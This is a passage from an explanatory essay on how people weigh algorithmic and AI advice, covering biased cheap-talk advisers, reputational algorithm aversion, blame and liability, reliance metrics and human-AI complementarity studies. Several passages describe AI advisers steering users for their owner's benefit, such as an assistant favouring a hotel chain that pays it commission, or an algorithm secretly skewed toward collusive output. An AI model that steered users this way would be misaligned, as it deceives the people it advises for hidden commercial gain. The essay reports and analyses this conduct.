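The boundary is below the middle because the adviser wants to exaggerate. With a bias of 0.1, each range has to be 0.4 wider than the one below it, so two ranges would be 0.3 and 0.7 wide. Three ranges would need a total width of at least 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which is more than the whole scale, so he can have at most two believable messages. If his bias were 0.25 or more, she couldn't believe anything he said.

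The message "below" also gives her more information than "above", because it narrows the truth to a range less than half as wide. Advice against the adviser's own interest deserves more weight. The same applies to rankings. Suppose a shopping site scores products for quality out of 100 and adds 10 points to its own brand. A rival product that still comes first is more than 10 points better than the site's own, whereas a site product that comes first may be up to 10 points worse than the rival.

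The investor's suspicion is rational, but it makes her decisions less accurate. With two messages, her typical error is about 0.18, compared with 0.29 if she gets no advice. If she could bind herself to do whatever the adviser said, he would always have her invest 0.1 too much, a smaller error than 0.18. But a promise to trust him wouldn't bind her, because once she heard an exact number she would want to subtract from it.

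### Whether an algorithm is a strategic adviser

A fixed formula doesn't change in response to how people interpret it. If it always adds 0.1 to the true value and the investor knows this, she can subtract 0.1 and recover the truth exactly. Fixed algorithms have an advantage here, because the same bias would force a human adviser to be vague.

However, if the firm that trains the algorithm sees that customers subtract 0.1, it can release a version that adds 0.2. Some algorithms also adjust to their users' responses without anyone deciding that they should. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) analyzes a sender that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different messages and repeats those that worked. It proves that no stable language can develop when the sender and the receiver have different goals.

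*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that cheap talk is the right model for large language models that give advice, because they answer after seeing the user's situation and can't commit to a way of answering that outsiders can verify. In the alternative model, the adviser publishes a rule for what to say in every situation and sticks to it. A firm could move its product closer to that model by freezing a version and letting outsiders test it.

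The theory may also be too pessimistic. *Truthful AI Advisors* cites laboratory experiments in which people passed on less information as their interests diverged from the listener's, but often still more than the theory allows. It proposes that language models trained to follow instructions may be similarly honest. That would help users, but the honesty would come from training, which the firm can change.

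A listener's own information doesn't necessarily protect her from a biased adviser. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) extends the cheap-talk model to a listener who has some unbiased evidence, and shows that the adviser's messages may then become less informative. A doctor with her own opinion could therefore get vaguer advice from a biased source than a colleague without one.

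### Users who don't allow for the adviser's motive

All of this assumes that the listener reasons about what the adviser wants. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) note that a conflict of interest gives a decision maker reason to interpret advice in light of the expert's bias. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model a decision maker who doesn't consider what the adviser wants and averages the recommendations she gets, weighting each by how accurate she thinks its source is. The adviser chooses his recommendation to steer her toward a target.

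Suppose the shop manager expects to sell 100 coats and gives the supplier's forecast the same weight as her own. If the supplier wants her to order 140, it can forecast 180. If she becomes more cautious and gives its forecast a weight of one quarter, it can forecast 260 and she will still order 140. Giving advice less weight protects her from an adviser who makes honest mistakes, but not from one who can predict how much weight she will give it. A real manager would probably become suspicious of a forecast of 260, but Liu and Sinchaisri's decision maker never does.

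A second opinion helps little if the supplier anticipates it. Suppose the manager also asks her own AI assistant, which forecasts 110, and she averages all three numbers. If the supplier knows that she will ask and can guess the assistant's forecast, it can forecast 210, and she will again order 140. If there is only a 50 percent chance that she will ask, the supplier's best forecast is about 189. She then orders about 145 coats if she doesn't ask the assistant and 133 if she does, so even when the supplier is unsure whether she will ask, the second opinion moves her only a little closer to the truth. Liu and Sinchaisri tested how people combine such advice in an online experiment with 69 participants. Those who saw recommendations from two AI sources kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast, as the manager does.

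*Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people followed advice that the researchers had deliberately skewed. In groups of three, 129 British participants acted as firms and chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. The price fell as total production rose. If each firm does the best it can given what the others do, each produces 24.75 units and the price is 25.75. If all three hold back to 16.5 units, the price rises to 50.50 and each firm's profit goes up by a third, at the customers' expense.

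In each round, an algorithm recommended a quantity to produce to some participants. In one condition, Rebholz and colleagues set it, without telling participants, to recommend 8.25 units too few, which is the difference between the competitive and the collusive quantity. These participants kept production low and earned more than they could have in a competitive market. The study had only 43 groups across four conditions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

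The skewed advice served the participants who received it but harmed the imaginary customers, who had no say in whether to follow it. Rebholz and colleagues compare it with RealPage, whose software recommended rents to many large American landlords using pooled data from their competitors, and allegedly helped them raise rents in step. A landlord who followed those recommendations may have had no objection to premise 4. If the allegation is true, his tenants had good reason to object to the algorithm, however accurately it estimated what they could be made to pay.

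### What public distrust can reveal

People may also object to an algorithm because it does only part of the job. Lowens calls this a task mismatch. He imagines a woman choosing between a person and an algorithm for some task. She understands the algorithm completely and knows it is much better than anyone at predicting one thing the task requires. If she thinks the task involves more than that prediction, she can reasonably choose the person. The algorithm may leave out an important variable, or the task may call for discretion or a human touch.

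Lowens tested this explanation with a survey about bail. He told participants about an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will miss his trial far more accurately than judges do, then asked whether judges or the algorithm should decide who is released. A considerable share of those who preferred judges were worried about a task mismatch. He concludes that policymakers shouldn't automatically dismiss public outcry against an algorithm as irrational, because it may be a sign that the algorithm would have unintended consequences. The outcry is most valuable as a sign when policymakers have never been through the process themselves, such as applying for food benefits or immigrating.

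The survey is better evidence of why people object than of whether they are right. In the court Angelova and colleagues studied, the law didn't allow judges to consider a defendant's whole situation, as participants may think they should, so the algorithm had much the same task as the judges. Some people may also choose the judge first and look for a reason afterwards. Even a real mismatch in goals isn't always a reason to reject the algorithm, because a judge can use its prediction and decide everything else herself.

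Suppose one algorithm in five has the wrong task, and the public protests against 60 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest. A protest then raises the chance of a mismatch from 20 to 33 percent, which is enough to justify an investigation but not to scrap the algorithm. Lowens points out that both advocates and opponents of an algorithm can use the idea of a task mismatch to influence public opinion, which weakens protest as evidence of a mismatch.

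A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that an algorithm is doing the right task. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems use algorithms on a huge scale without many people knowing it. Patients can't object to a score they have never heard of, and even a patient who knew her score would have had no way to tell that it measured cost.

### Advisers with a human conflict of interest

Human advisers also have conflicts of interest. Financial advisers earn commissions, and surgeons get paid for surgery. If the adviser and the algorithm's owner both profit from bad advice, the conflict of interest is no reason to prefer the human.

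In the coat example, suppose the manager could also ask a sales representative whose errors have a spread of 25, compared with the formula's 20, and that she is unsure of each adviser's bias by 15 coats. The combined spread of error and bias is about 29 for the representative and 25 for the formula, so the formula is still the better adviser. The representative becomes better only if the manager's uncertainty about the formula's bias is more than about 21 coats. Below that threshold, the conflict of interest is a reason for her to give both advisers less weight and her own judgment more. It can justify aversion in the sense of using an algorithm less than its apparent accuracy would suggest, but not favoring a human adviser over it.

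The machine has a further advantage if outsiders can test it, because they can ask it the same question hundreds of times, which a human broker would notice. Suppose an AI assistant earns a commission from one hotel chain. Investigators could describe hotels from two chains, ask which it recommends, then swap the names and ask again. An assistant that ignored the names would pick each chain half the time. If it picked the paying chain in 130 of 200 answers, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and users would know roughly how far to discount its advice.

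Outside tests for bias are less useful if the firm can recognize investigators, or if the assistant steers each user differently according to what it knows about her. A sales representative influences only his own customers, while a firm whose assistant has millions of users can measure precisely how much steering they will tolerate. The comparison therefore favors the assistant over a human adviser when the firm keeps one version in use long enough for outsiders to measure its bias, and publishes what it earns from each recommendation. A human adviser who charges a flat fee compares better when the assistant changes every few weeks, gives every user different advice and earns money in ways users can't see.

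## Blame, liability and reputation

A professional who uses an algorithm can have a conflict of interest, because her patients or employer want the most accurate decision, while she also has to think about how the decision will look. If following the algorithm makes her seem unskilled, doing so has a downside for her besides the algorithm's errors, and premise 5 fails. But if people will blame her more for an error she makes by overriding the algorithm than for one she makes by following it, she has a reason to follow it even when she knows better.

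### Overriding to look skilled

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, shows how a perfectly rational worker can override an algorithm she knows is more accurate than she is. In his model, a worker forecasts something with two possible outcomes, such as whether a firm will meet its earnings target. Half of workers are low-skilled and half are high-skilled, and each worker knows which she is. The algorithm is more accurate than low-skilled workers but less accurate than high-skilled ones.

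The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and, later, the outcome. He doesn't know how skilled the worker is or what she privately expected. Her future pay depends on his opinion of her skill, so she reports whichever forecast will make him think it most likely that she is high-skilled.

Suppose that low-skilled workers are right 60 percent of the time, the algorithm 70 percent and high-skilled workers 80 percent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When a low-skilled worker disagrees with the algorithm, the chance that she is the one who is right is

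(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 39%

For a high-skilled worker, the same calculation gives 63 percent. The firm therefore gets the best forecasts if low-skilled workers always report the algorithm's forecast and high-skilled workers always report their own. Across both groups, forecasts would then be right 75 percent of the time.

Weitzner proves that this arrangement, in which only high-skilled workers override the algorithm, can't last. The manager would take any override as proof of high skill, even one that turned out wrong. If a worker reported the same forecast as the algorithm, the manager would put the chance that she is high-skilled at only 44 percent if the forecast was right and 17 percent if it was wrong. Every worker would therefore do best to contradict the algorithm every time, even when she agreed with it, and an override would no longer prove high skill.

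The model has only one stable outcome in which the manager still learns about skill from accurate forecasts. High-skilled workers always report their own forecast. A low-skilled worker who disagrees with the algorithm sometimes follows it and sometimes overrides it, at a rate that makes the two choices equally good for her reputation. With these accuracies, Weitzner's equation implies that she follows it only about 11 percent of the time. The manager then estimates the chance that a worker is high-skilled as follows:

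| Worker's forecast | If it turns out right | If it turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the algorithm's | 55% | 30% |
| Opposite to the algorithm's | 60% | 36% |

A low-skilled worker who overrides the algorithm has a 39 percent chance of getting the 60 and a 61 percent chance of getting the 36, an average of about 45 percent. If she follows it, she has a 61 percent chance of getting the 55 and a 39 percent chance of getting the 30, which also averages about 45 percent. She knows the algorithm is probably right, but she gains nothing by following it.

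Forecasts are then right 70.6 percent of the time. Without an algorithm they would be right 70 percent, because workers in the model report honestly when accuracy is the only way to impress the manager. The firm gets only 0.6 of the 5 percentage points that the algorithm could have added.

Weitzner also proves that low-skilled workers override the algorithm more often when it is less certain, although the firm would still want them to follow it as long as it is more accurate than they are. They follow it in about 5 percent of disagreements if its accuracy falls from 70 to 65 percent, and in about 17 percent if it rises to 75 percent. One reason is that overriding a weaker algorithm is more likely to turn out right. Another is that high-skilled workers disagree with a weaker algorithm more often, so overriding it looks more like what a skilled worker would do.

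The outcome is worse for the firm if skill is rare. If only one worker in ten is high-skilled, then by the same reasoning low-skilled workers still follow the algorithm in about 11 percent of disagreements, and forecasts are right only 63 percent of the time, 7 percentage points less often than the algorithm alone.

Weitzner suggests that concern for reputation may partly explain the poor results in the bail court that Angelova and colleagues studied, where skill was about as rare. His model also fits their finding that more skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates. With the accuracies above, low-skilled workers in his model override in 41 percent of all cases and high-skilled workers in 38 percent. But judges who overrated themselves would produce the same pattern. The model also assumes that workers know how skilled they are, which is hard for bail judges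 to learn from selective feedback.

### How patients and colleagues judge people who use algorithms

Weitzner's manager thinks less of workers who follow the algorithm because low-skilled workers follow it more often. As evidence that people make such judgments in practice, Weitzner cites research on how patients rate doctors. In an early study, *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007) asked students to imagine that they might have a broken ankle or a blood clot in a deep vein. The students thought less of a doctor who used a computer to help diagnose them.

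People who rate a doctor lower for using a computerized aid might object to the computer or to the doctor needing help at all. *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* (Shaffer, Probst and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments with written scenarios, the first of which separated these explanations. People rated doctors higher when they decided alone or after consulting colleagues than when they used the electronic tool, according to ECRI's *Why Are Patients More Concerned When Physicians Use Decision Support Tools?* (2013). Shaffer told the radio station KBIA (2013) that patients had no problem with a doctor who sought advice from an expert, but that the computerized aid worried them.

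This doesn't fit Weitzner's explanation well. A doctor who asks a colleague also reveals that she is unsure, but patients didn't hold that against her. Shaffer hypothesizes that patients see their relationship with the doctor as a human connection and worry that a computer will weaken it. If so, they are reacting to the machine rather than to what its use reveals about the doctor's skill.

Later studies are more favorable to doctors who use algorithms, though not uniformly. *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (2024) found that people had less trust in the competence and integrity of doctors who used decision support in a high-risk case, but that using it made no difference in a low-risk case.

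Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, asked 730 British adults to imagine seeing a doctor about stomach pain and constipation. The doctor always consulted a computer program, which recommended a test to rule out a serious disease. When the test was noninvasive, people were about 20 points more satisfied on a scale from 0 to 100 if the doctor followed the advice. Only about 6 percent thought doctors should never use such programs.

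Because every doctor in Nurek and Kostopoulou's study used the program, the results don't show whether patients would have preferred one who didn't. Following the advice always meant ordering the test, so participants may have been rewarding the doctor's caution rather than the decision to follow the program. Four in five participants had a university degree, which may have made them more comfortable with computers than the average patient.

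Colleagues can also judge people harshly for using AI. *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers* (Shein, 2025) describes a Duke University study in which people saw colleagues who used AI tools as less competent and less motivated. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) cites a study by Haiyang Yang and colleagues in which doctors thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. These are opinions about imagined or described people, and they matter for algorithm aversion only if professionals anticipate them and change how they work.

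### How people act when others can see

Almog tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers through the online labor market Upwork to sort blurred images into 16 categories, such as cat, clock and truck. For each of 50 images, a worker chose a category, saw the category recommended by an AI that was right 85 percent of the time, and could then switch to the AI's choice. A human resources specialist later scored the workers, and a better score raised their chance of being rehired at double the pay.

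The specialist saw how often each worker's final answers were right and, for two-thirds of the workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told workers what the specialist would see. He also told them that the specialist had instructions to look for the people who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

No worker was more accurate alone than the AI, but those whose reliance was visible switched to its answer less often, for 26.2 percent of images compared with 30.5 percent for the others. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched 56 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent. Their final accuracy was 76.4 percent, compared with 79.1 percent. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers without improving them. In a simulation, they lost about as much accuracy as they would have by overriding the AI on extra images at random.

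To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose whether the public feedback on their profile would praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. About 12 percent chose confidence when the feedback left out how much they had used the AI, compared with 26 percent when they expected the feedback to include it. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track record did not change how they used the AI.

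Their fear of being marked down was justified, at least when other workers did the rating. Almog asked returning workers to rate 20 of their peers and paid them more if their match did well. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a rating by 1 point, while an extra percentage point of reliance on the AI lowered it by 0.36 points. Some penalty may make sense, because a worker who often switched to the AI's answer may often have been wrong at first. But the raters wanted partners who would do well at a task in which the AI would help again.

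In Almog's model, a worker who wants to be accurate should switch whenever she is less than 85 percent sure of her own answer, but one who wants a high rating from these peers should switch only when she is less than 49 percent sure (85 − 36).

The workers seem to have held back even more than that. When their reliance was visible, it fell by 4.3 points and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points, so they lost an average of about 0.63 of a correct answer for each switch they gave up. By their peers' ratings, avoiding a switch made up for losing only 0.36 of a correct answer. If the specialist had scored as the peers did, workers would have got slightly better scores by ignoring that their reliance was visible. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the specialist may have punished reliance more severely than the peers did.

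Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, found a similar effect when participants had no job to win. The 220 participants did the same kind of task for a $5 bonus that depended only on whether they got one randomly chosen image right, then joined a short video call to hear the result. Half of them knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average. This half switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

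The lost accuracy cost them about 14 cents in expected bonus. Giving that up to avoid an awkward moment on a call isn't an obvious mistake.

### When following an algorithm gives cover

Other evidence suggests that following an algorithm protects a person from blame. In the experiments by Shaffer and colleagues, participants thought doctors who used the computerized aid were less capable, but were less likely to hold them responsible for bad outcomes, according to The Hospitalist. Nurek and Kostopoulou describe similar findings by Pezzo and Pezzo, who gave psychology students a story about a medical diagnosis. When a doctor followed an aid's advice and missed the diagnosis, students judged him less negligent than a doctor who had no aid. When the advice was right, they rated his decision lower than the same correct decision made without an aid. Pezzo and Pezzo suggest that people give the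 aid some of the credit and some of the blame.

In Weitzner's model, by contrast, a worker's reputation is worst when both she and the algorithm are wrong. The two results differ because the manager is judging the worker's skill, while the students are judging whether the doctor acted reasonably. Professionals may therefore override the algorithm too often if they worry about promotion, and follow it too often if they worry about lawsuits.

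In American malpractice cases, jurors help decide whether a doctor is liable. Some legal scholars have argued that a doctor takes on more liability if she follows an AI's advice to depart from standard care. Doctors who believe this can best protect themselves by following an AI only when it recommends what they would have done anyway, but then it can't improve their decisions.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) studied the views of potential jurors by asking 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice.

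When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted its advice faced a lower risk of liability than those who rejected it, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, rejecting its advice and giving standard care did not similarly lower their risk. Stremitzer concludes in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that malpractice law need not discourage the use of AI. He adds that a doctor who strongly believes the AI is wrong should still not follow it.

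More recent research on radiologists points to a stronger pressure to follow the AI. People consider a radiologist more liable for missing a disease if the AI had flagged it than if no AI was involved, according to AJMC (2026), which suggests that patients may expect too much of AI. In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, mock jurors judged a hypothetical malpractice case, and their view of the doctor's liability depended on how the AI fitted into her workflow, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Hospitals can therefore change a radiologist's legal risk by changing how she works with the AI, even if its accuracy stays the same.

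A radiologist who misses a disease the AI flagged deserves some of the extra blame, because the flag was evidence and gave her more reason to look again. But jurors, like the professionals they judge, get selective feedback, because they only hear about cases that ended in harm. Suppose a radiologist overrides the AI ten times in a year and is right nine times. The nine patients who avoided an unnecessary procedure have no reason to sue, so a jury could hear only about the tenth.

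### Recommendations that change the cost of errors

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) show how such blame affects decisions. They call a person's preferences recommendation-dependent if the same mistake is worse for her when she made it against an algorithm's recommendation. One reason may be that overrides trigger audits or public criticism. Another may be loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. She may treat the recommendation as the normal choice and anything worse than its result as a loss.

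Suppose a judge counts an unnecessary detention as costing 1 unit and misconduct by a released defendant as costing 4. She should detain a defendant if his risk of misconduct is above

1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

Now suppose that her loss from misconduct grows by another 4 units if the algorithm had recommended detention, because reporters will ask why she ignored it. Her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 4), or about 11 percent.

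Suppose the algorithm recommends detention for a man with a bad record, but the judge has learned in court that he has a new job and a stable home, and she correctly puts his risk at 15 percent. The expected loss by the public's standard is 0.85 if she detains him and 0.60 if she releases him, so she should release him. But her own expected loss from releasing him is 0.15 × 8 = 1.2, so she detains him. She had the kind of private information that makes an override worthwhile, and the recommendation kept her from acting on it.

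A recommendation to release can make her too willing to release if it shields her from blame. If she would get only half the usual blame for misconduct after such a recommendation, her threshold rises to 1/(1 + 2), or 33 percent. She would then release a defendant whose risk she puts at 30 percent, which is above the public's threshold. In both cases she follows the algorithm too closely, even though her estimate of the defendant's risk is correct.

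Evidence from judges fits parts of this account. Work by Albright, cited by Almog, suggests that recommendations may protect judges' reputations when they make visible mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite Albright's finding that recommendations change how bail judges weigh risks. The judges who followed more recommendations to detain just before an election had reason to fear blame for releasing a defendant. But Almog points out that an election changes both how closely the public watches judges and what the judges stand to lose, so it is unclear which of the two affected them.

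The judges that Angelova and colleagues studied overrode more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to detain, so any extra blame for doing so did not stop them in most of those cases.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing what the algorithm recommends. If judges are afraid to go against a recommendation to detain, the algorithm should recommend release instead in some borderline cases. It could also make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. The judge would lose a little information, but she could use her own knowledge without extra blame for departing from the algorithm. This assumes that the public treats the lack of a recommendation as neutral. If a newspaper can find out that the unpublished score was 19 percent, the judge may still feel bound by it.

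### Who pays for an error

In 2026, a human clinician still makes the final decision in most medical uses of AI, and so takes on much of the legal risk. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, calls the question of who should be liable deeply contested. Online platforms benefit because AI lets doctors see patients faster, but individual doctors bear substantial legal and reputational risk when a diagnosis is wrong. Xiao models a platform that can choose how much of the cost of an error its doctors pay.

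In the main example, a wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 2,000 units. A doctor can quickly confirm the AI's diagnosis, which takes 5 minutes and 50 units of effort and is right 90 percent of the time. She can also make her own, which takes 10 minutes and 110 units of effort and is right 95 percent of the time.

| Doctor's share of the cost of an error | Her expected cost if she confirms the AI's diagnosis | Her expected cost if she makes her own |
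|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 + 80 = 130 | 110 + 40 = 150 |
| 60% | 50 + 120 = 170 | 110 + 60 = 170 |
| 70% | 50 + 140 = 190 | 110 + 70 = 180 |

In Xiao's example, the doctor makes her own diagnoses only if she bears more than 60 percent of the cost of an error. The platform sets her share at 40 percent, so she confirms the AI's diagnoses instead. The platform then needs five doctors instead of nine, but patients get five more wrong diagnoses in every 100. If an error costs 4,000 instead of 2,000, the doctor makes her own diagnoses once her share exceeds 30 percent. Xiao chose the figures so that either method could be best for the platform, so they illustrate the incentives but don't estimate them.

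Xiao assumes that the AI is less accurate than a careful doctor, so more liability makes the doctor reject it, with good reason. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time and the doctor 90 percent, she would use the AI even if she paid the whole cost of every error, because it would save her both effort and errors. Her expected cost would be 150 with the AI (50 for effort and 100 for errors) and 310 without it (110 for effort and 200 for errors).

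Liability for errors can make a doctor averse to a better algorithm if she pays more for an error she made by following the algorithm than for one she made by following custom, but liability by itself doesn't have this effect. If she paid nothing for customary errors and the full cost of the AI's errors, her own diagnosis would cost her 110 and the AI's would cost her 150. She would reject the AI, and her patients would get twice as many wrong diagnoses.

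### Rational for whom

In Weitzner's model, the low-skilled worker correctly believes that the algorithm is better than she is, but overriding it serves her own interests as well as following it would. Her choice is a mistake only when judged by everyone's interests together. More evidence of the algorithm's accuracy won't stop her unless it also changes what the manager thinks of workers who override the algorithm.

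The same behavior is harder to excuse in doctors and judges. They have a duty to their patients and defendants, and they breach it when they protect their own reputations at those people's expense. But hospitals and courts choose how to reward and blame their staff, so they share responsibility for the result.

Some professionals may also be wrong about how others will judge them, and better information could help them. A doctor who rejects good advice because she expects a jury to punish her for following it may change her mind when she learns what mock jurors decided. Information helped Almog's workers less, probably because they were right to expect a penalty. Even Almog's instruction that the specialist should consider only accuracy wasn't enough to reassure them.

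Keeping their use of the AI private did work. Weitzner considers a similar remedy, showing the algorithm's forecast only to the worker, so that the manager can judge her only by her accuracy. He doubts that this is practical, because the people who maintain the algorithm will want to see its forecasts. An employer also needs a record of overrides to find out which kinds help. The technical staff could keep that record, and the manager who decides on pay and promotion could see only the worker's final accuracy.

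Managers can also make it normal to use an algorithm. Almog mentions a study by Grimon and Mills, one of the few in which people did better with an algorithm's recommendations. The people were child protection workers deciding which reported families to investigate. Their managers encouraged them to consult the tool in team meetings, which may have removed the stigma of using it. The workers were also trained on what they knew that the algorithm didn't, so the improvement may have come from better judgment instead.

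## Less aversion versus better reliance

Managers can get their staff to use an algorithm more by making its use normal. Whether the staff then make better decisions depends on when they follow it. Calibrated reliance means following an algorithm when that gives the better expected result, and not otherwise. People can become less averse to an algorithm without their reliance on it becoming better calibrated.

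Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 60, only the AI is right on 20, only the person on 10, and neither on 10. Alone, the person gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. They disagree on 30 questions, and her score with the AI's help depends on whose answer she chooses for those.

| How she handles the 30 disagreements | Times she follows the AI | Right advice she follows | Wrong advice she rejects | Correct answers out of 100 |
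|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI in half of them, at random | 15 | 50% | 50% | 75 |
| Follows it in 80 percent, at random | 24 | 80% | 20% | 78 |
| Always follows it | 30 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Follows it more often when it is right | 19 | 80% | 70% | 83 |

Persuading her to follow the AI more often, without teaching her when to, can raise her score from 75 to at most 80. At 80, she is following it every time, so her own answers make no difference. She would reach 83 if she followed it in 80 percent of the disagreements where it is right and only 30 percent of those where it is wrong. She would then follow it 19 times. A colleague who followed it in a random 80 percent of disagreements would do so 24 times and get five fewer answers right. An employer who counted only how often people followed the AI would rank her below that colleague.

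If a person follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, the percentage of right advice she follows and the percentage of wrong advice she rejects add up to 100. A higher sum shows discrimination, meaning that she can to some extent tell good advice from bad. But a little discrimination isn't enough to justify overriding a better adviser. If she follows 60 percent of the right advice and rejects 60 percent of the wrong advice, she gets 60 + 12 + 6 = 78 answers right, two fewer than if she always followed the AI.

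### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that match the percentages in the table. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

- relative AI reliance = cases in which she switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / all cases in which her first answer was wrong and the AI was right
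- relative self-reliance = cases in which she keeps a right answer against the AI's wrong one / all cases in which her first answer was right and the AI was wrong

Both measures require her to answer before she sees the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which collected a first answer this way.

An older approach looks only at whether the person's final answer matches the AI's advice and whether that advice was right. In the example, the AI is wrong on 20 questions, and the person who gets 83 right ends up agreeing with it on 13 of them, so the older approach counts her as accepting 65 percent of its wrong advice. But on 10 of those 13 she had already given the same wrong answer herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell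 whether the person relied on the AI or on her own judgment. Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave those 10 cases out, so she accepts wrong advice in 3 of the remaining 10, or 30 percent. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older approach and ten used Schemmer and colleagues', so two papers could report very different rates of over-reliance for the same behavior.

Both approaches also score a decision by its outcome. Suppose the person is unsure of her own answer in 19 of the 30 disagreements, and the AI is right in 16 of them. In the other 11 she is confident, and the AI is right in only 4. With her information, the best policy is to follow the AI when she is unsure and herself when she is confident, which gives the 83 correct answers in the table. Yet judged by outcomes, she relied on the AI too much three times and too little four times.

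A relative self-reliance of 70 percent may therefore be ideal in one experiment and poor in another. Guo and colleagues' rational benchmark avoids this problem. Schemmer and colleagues' measures are still useful for comparing two groups that do the same task, because an intervention that improves discrimination should raise one percentage without lowering the other as much.

### Whether people and AI do better together

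Complementarity means that a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone, as in the row with 83 correct answers. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people helped by an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

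The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone, and it also varied with the task. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. In decisions with a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.27. In tasks such as writing or making images, it did better by 0.19, although that gain on its own could be due to chance.

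Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in each. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, and with the AI they reached 69 percent. They classified pictures of birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. If everyone had always followed the AI, accuracy would have been 4 points higher than people achieved with its help on the reviews and 17 points lower on the birds.

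Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. A rough calculation supports this. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, someone who followed 80 percent of the right advice and rejected 70 percent of the wrong advice would have scored about 77 percent on the reviews and 86 percent on the birds. The actual participants scored lower than that on the reviews and higher on the birds.

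Comparing a human-AI combination with the better of the two alone sets a high standard, because researchers identify the better one after seeing the results. A hospital that hasn't tested an AI against its doctors doesn't know which is better. For that hospital, a combination that reliably beats its doctors may be an improvement even if it does worse than the AI alone.

The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports the October 2026 results, which cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI alone. The researchers checked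 only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI checked others.

Human-AI combinations did better in experiments that divided the work, for instance by giving the person and the AI different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance. Dividing the work may help because nobody has to judge, case by case, whose answer to trust. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues don't claim the division caused the gain.

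### Assistants that are always wrong

In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students' trust in a language model started high and fell only when they saw it make mistakes. In the fourth experiment, they sided with a language model 83 percent of the time and with a human adviser 65 percent. Many discussions of aversion assume instead that people start out trusting algorithms too little.

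The third experiment tested what a good or bad record does to that trust. Its 420 students answered two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a language model or read a one-line hint from it. On the first four questions, the model argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. The fifth was a question that the student had answered correctly and was, on average, 95 percent sure about. The model then argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had a conversation with it, these shares gave up their correct answer:

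| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38 and 48 percent could be chance, so only the students who got feedback seem to have learned which assistant to trust. But they had learned about the assistant rather than the question in front of them, so the assistant with the perfect record misled two thirds of them.

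Those students relied on the AI far too much by Schemmer and colleagues' measures, but they may have reasoned well given what they knew. The researchers had chosen the first four questions so that each student had been confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two. A student who had just seen the model get all four right, while she got two wrong despite being confident, had good reason to believe the model over herself.

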